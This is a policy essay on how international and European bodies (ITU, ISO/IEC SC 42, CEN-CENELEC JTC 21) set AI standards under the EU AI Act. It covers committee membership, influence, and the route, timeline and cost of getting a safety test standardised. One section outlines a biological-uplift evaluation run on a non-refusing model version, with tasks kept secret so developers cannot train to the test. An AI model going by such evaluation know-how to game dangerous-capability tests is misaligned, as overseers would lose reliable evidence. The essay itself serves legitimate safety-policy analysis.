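In March 2025 the ITU adopted Recommendation F.748.44, on benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the standard's backers call it the first international standard of its kind and are building a testing system on it. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads work on the testing system. In July 2026 the ITU also announced two focus groups. One, under Chinese leadership, covers AI in robots. Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales and the French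 and Korean governments back the other, which covers verifying the identity of AI agents.

Chinese organisations have a leading role in the work on agents, as they did in the ITU's surveillance standards, but this work has a wider group of sponsors. Arnaud Taddei of the American chipmaker Broadcom, who chairs the ITU's study group on security, blames Western companies' absence on their own lack of effort. He complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while their Chinese counterparts have planned and organised.

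As with the surveillance texts, a ministry could write the benchmark into a tender even if no government made it compulsory. But a general benchmark mainly shows how well a model performs, and a high-scoring model can still be dangerous.

### Europe's committee and the AI Act

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in 2021. It matters outside Europe because it exchanges texts with SC 42. About a third of all CEN standards originated at ISO, according to ECOS. JTC 21 has let SC 42 lead on several subjects, including the logging of events in AI systems and statistical tests of neural networks. American, Chinese and Japanese experts therefore help write texts that could gain legal weight in Europe.

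ISO texts do not gain that weight automatically. ETUC reported in September 2025 that JTC 21's members had voted 21 to 0, with five abstentions, to propose ISO/IEC 42001 for adoption as a European standard. But the European Commission, which has no vote in the committee, ruled that the standard did not meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system. It found that the standard and the Act have different purposes and define risk differently. JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, which in late 2025 became the first text requested by the Commission to go out for public comment. The clearest case of influence on an AI standard thus came from a regulator that could refuse to recognise the result.

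The Commission's request covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the separate duties of companies that build general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts and published in July 2025, covers those duties, and the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. Companies whose models pose systemic risks, including loss of control over the model, have additional duties. The most detailed European guidance on advanced models therefore comes from outside the standards bodies.

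In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that it had not yet cited any standard in support of the AI Act. Until it cites a standard, a company that follows that standard is not legally presumed to comply with the Act. In the United States, Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, named ISO/IEC 42001 among the frameworks a company could follow. California's 2025 law on the most advanced ("frontier") AI models requires large developers to explain how they take account of international standards, but does not name any.

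JTC 21 is running late, which the Commission attributes largely to a shortage of technical experts. In October 2025 the board that oversees the work allowed drafts to skip the final vote if they passed the vote at the public comment stage. It also asked JTC 21 to have small groups of already active experts finish the six most delayed drafts. Some members objected. The measures will probably save time, but they favour people whose employers pay them to be active.

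In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until standards and other guidance were ready, subject to a final date. A slow committee would then delay the law as well as the standard. Companies that want more time would benefit from the delay, whether or not they caused it.

### Who sits in the committees

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). Academics made up 16% and civil society 9%, according to figures the group gave the European Commission, cited in the Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). In its report *Bias baked in* (2025), the group argues that companies are writing the rules for their own products.

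The Commission cites a different figure, from a 2025 survey by JTC 21, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of its experts. The two counts may be compatible, because the survey relied on members to answer a questionnaire and its independents may include self-employed consultants, whom the campaigners grouped with companies. Outsiders cannot check, because the membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

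The Commission defends the industry's role by arguing that companies have the necessary expertise and will have to apply the standards. It rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups because they would exclude AI developers. It also argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that important questions about transparency remained, and asked for a meeting before mid-June.

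About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to ETUC. Those from outside industry included the consumer body ANEC, trade unions, a network of equality bodies called Equinet, the children's rights group 5Rights, and ForHumanity, which writes audit criteria for AI. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, had people on national delegations and is the clearest example of such a group taking part.

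Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms, leads the working group drafting the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. SBS and the trade unions proposed a task group to bring in under-represented interests, and JTC 21 set it up in 2023. ANEC has experts in every working group and has published a checklist for judging whether a standard protects fundamental rights.

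It is much harder to establish what these groups have changed in the standards. A draft on risk management received more than 1,300 comments and one on quality management more than 1,100, but the committee does not publish them. At the UN vehicle forum, where papers are public, a one-word change can be traced to the road-safety group ETSC and three governments. No comparable record exists for SaferAI or ANEC, so nobody outside the committee can say which of their proposals it accepted.

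The trade unions do not claim much influence. In a presentation to officials, published by CEN and CENELEC (2026), their representative said that only professional standardisers could afford to take part, and that the unions' right to give a formal opinion on a draft was "nice to have" but had "limited teeth". The 34 national members vote on the standards, and the confederation does not have an expert to send to each of them.

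SC 42 publishes even less about its members. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists the committee's officers by country but not by employer. The United States provided the chair and the committee manager, and Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China each led one of the five main working groups. ISO's public list of liaison organisations is more informative. By mid-2026 it included 25 in Category A, up from 19 in November 2024, and three in Category C, which is limited to single working groups.

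Six of the 25 are public international bodies, including the OECD and UNESCO. Consumers International and the European trade unions represent consumers and workers. Two others work closely on AI: Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and non-profits, and MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a human rights group, has Category C status. No organisation on either list works mainly on catastrophic risks from advanced models.

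Even organisations with a seat cannot always send someone to meetings. None of the contributors to the trade unions' newsletter could go to SC 42's October 2025 meeting in Sydney, so they had to rely on the documents. After Canada proposed in 2025 to make joining easier, SC 42 surveyed its national members on how they bring in new people.

### The Seoul Statement and the AI for Good Global Commission

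ISO, the IEC and the ITU issued the Seoul Statement at a summit in South Korea on 2 December 2025. In it they made four joint commitments: to consider social as well as technical questions when writing standards, to improve their understanding of how standards affect human rights, to build a more inclusive community, and to work with companies and governments on AI skills. The announcement, ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), contains no deadlines and no offer of new seats or money. A group whose liaison application fails could quote the statement in its support, but could not enforce it.

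Seven months later, the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission at its annual summit in Geneva. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, are co-chairs, and the ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is vice-chair, according to ITEdgeNews' *AI beckons to everyone everywhere* (2026). Its more than 40 members include heads of state, UN officials and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. The American and Chinese governments did not join.

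Civil society groups objected at once. ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026) announced a joint letter from more than 45 organisations and experts, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Center for Democracy & Technology and 5Rights. In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin*, the signatories asked for independent civil society and academic members, a permanent way for other groups to contribute, and an explanation of how the Commission relates to other UN work on AI. They offered to meet her in Geneva that week.

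*About the Commission* already lists civil society among the groups whose leaders the AI for Good Global Commission brings together, and adds that the Commission's work will complement the UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI governance. This partly covers the third request but not the first two. However, Stokel-Walker found no civil society or academic voices among the members.

The practical stakes for standards are small because the Commission meets once a year and issues calls to action, but cannot make rules or approve an ITU text. Its model is the Broadband Commission, which issued more than 70 recommendations in fifteen years, according to *Another Commission for Global AI Governance* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). A quarter of the world's people are still offline. A group that wants to change the ITU's benchmark would gain more from sector membership, with a fee waiver if it qualifies,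 than from a seat on the Commission. The signatories' objection is more about which subjects leaders hear about, and from whom.

### How a safety group could get a test into an ISO/IEC standard

A small non-profit might want ISO and the IEC to adopt a test of whether an AI model helps beginners make a biological weapon. Volunteers attempt harmless tasks that need similar skills, half with the model and half with only an internet search. The testers use a version of the model that does not refuse requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. They report how much better the group with the model did, with the margin of error. The standard would specify this procedure but not the tasks, since publishing them could help attackers and let developers train their models to score well.

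The group can begin by joining the national committee that follows SC 42 in its own country. *Standards development for the EU AI Act* (White and Larsson, 2025) describes how Lund University took this route by supporting membership of the Swedish committee on AI. The group then has to persuade the other members, who may include AI companies, to submit its idea as a national proposal. SC 42's members vote on whether to start a project. Approval requires two thirds of the votes, not counting abstentions, and at least five countries must offer experts.

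The table assumes that 30 countries vote at each stage and that the project follows ISO's 36-month schedule. The first row and the way the 36 months are divided are estimates.

| Stage | Time | What can stop the test |
|---|---|---|
| National committee agrees to propose it | 6 months | A sustained objection in the committee |
| Vote to start the project | 3 months | 11 votes against, or fewer than five countries offering experts |
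| Drafting and comments | 24 months | Failure to agree, or changes that weaken the test |
| Translation and vote on the draft | 5 months | 8 votes against |
| Corrections, any final vote, publication | 7 months | 8 votes against, if there is a final vote |

The three-month vote is realistic. A JTC 1 proposal on the governance of information technology went to its members on 31 July 2026 with a deadline of 23 October (ISO, 2026). Eight votes against the draft can defeat it, because eight is more than a quarter of 30 votes. A multinational opposed to the test could therefore focus on persuading eight national committees.

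The whole process takes 45 months, so a group that started in January 2027 would see its test published around October 2030. If one expert worked on it one day a week at €600 a day and made seven trips at €2,500 each, the cost would be about €135,000, or €36,000 a year. The annual cost would be about a tenth of the €366,000 the EU gives the trade union confederation each year for all its standards work. Trials with volunteers to show that the test works would cost extra.

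A group with members in several countries could instead apply for liaison status, which would let it propose the project itself. This would be no faster than the national route if SC 42's members took six months to vote on the application, but the group might save time by working through MLCommons or Partnership on AI, which already have liaison status. Either way, it would still need governments or national bodies to vote for its text. The best-placed organisation would use both routes, with its own expert in the working group and allies in several national committees.

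The group has two quicker options. It could ask SC 42 to add its procedure to the red-teaming text, which would avoid a vote on a new project. That text is a technical specification, which passes with two thirds of the votes and has no separate limit on votes against, but carries less authority than a full standard. Alternatively, an organisation that JTC 1 has approved to do so can submit a finished specification directly for a vote. The Linux Foundation did this with rules for managing open-source licences, which became an ISO/IEC standard in 2020. This approach moves most of the drafting outside ISO, where the group has more control, and could cut the formal stages to about a year.

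SC 42's record suggests that 45 months is a fair estimate. In October 2020, the committee agreed to hold a vote on starting its explainability project, and it published the text in 2025. Its classification of the information that makes AI systems transparent took from October 2021 to late 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about a year into that project. Requirements for the bodies that certify AI management took less than three years. The committee put guidance on human oversight to a vote in 2023, and it was still a draft in early 2026.

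A developer that released a major model every four months would release 11 models in 45 months. The example test might remain useful at that pace because it measures what people can do with a model, not how the model works. Fixed tasks would become outdated, as would a pass mark based on what today's models can do. AI agents that carry out the steps themselves could also make the comparison between two groups of human beginners less relevant.

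### Alternatives to the standards bodies

Government AI institutes can change their tests much faster than ISO can revise its standards. Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of these institutes in November 2024, and its members have tested models together to compare their methods. The institutes can work with classified information and sometimes get access to models before release. ISO working groups can't expect to do either. But China was not among the network's founders, and a government can change its institute's priorities or withdraw from the network. The test results are not binding unless a regulator or developer acts on them.

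AI developers have their own organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It publishes guidance on how its members assess biological and cyber risks. The members have the models, staff and test results to write a usable method within months. But they would be writing the test for their own products, as the cigarette companies did in CORESTA, although the AI developers have published much more about the dangers of their products.

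The UN has set up a 40-member scientific panel, which presented its first report in July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI, according to IISD (2026). Like the UN's scientific committee on radiation, the panel reviews evidence but does not set limits. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, but China wants to build alternative institutions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

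On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). In 2025 more than 300 prominent figures urged governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to ETUC. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, said in July that binding global rules were essentially out of reach in the present political climate. If governments did agree on a framework, they would need tests for it, and the institutes, developers and standards bodies could all contribute.

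### Should formal standards bodies handle frontier AI?

Formal standards bodies can reach countries and companies that other organisations cannot. The United States and China lead working groups in the same ISO/IEC committee, and neither controls the result. A finished standard is easy to write into a law, a contract or an insurance policy, and trade rules encourage governments to use it. Auditors and laboratories in many countries already know how to certify companies against ISO standards. A company cannot withdraw a published ISO standard that becomes inconvenient, though it could leave a voluntary forum for that reason.

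Much of what regulators need also changes slowly. Definitions, auditor qualifications, the contents of incident reports and the records developers must keep will not go out of date with each new model. Several of SC 42's projects cover these subjects, where a three-year delay does less harm than it would to a test of what the newest models can do.

Opponents say that some AI questions should not go to these committees. The legal scholar Karen Yeung and her co-author, Shaw, argue that well-resourced companies can shape technical standards to suit their commercial interests and weaken the protection of people's rights. They want the Commission to take charge of politically contested subjects by issuing its own "common specifications", according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The AI Act gives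 the Commission this power, but in early 2026 the Commission had no plans to use it and preferred to wait for JTC 21's results.

Yeung and Shaw's argument concerns high-risk systems, where disputes are often about values such as fairness. Most governments and developers agree that AI-assisted biological attacks should be prevented, so bias in the goal is less of a worry for dangerous capabilities. Secrecy is a bigger problem, because experts cannot discuss the most revealing parts of a biological test in a committee of 30 countries, and a government institute would probably refuse to supply those parts. An ISO/IEC text could cover the test procedure and reporting, but another organisation would have to hold the test tasks and keep them up to date.

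A weak standard could also do harm. If SC 42 adopted a dangerous-capability test that nearly every model passed, developers could cite a passing result as proof of safety. A government that demanded more might have to justify its stricter requirements under trade rules, as countries with strict rules on infant formula have had to do. Safety groups that stay away because the process is slow would have little say in whether such a test is adopted.
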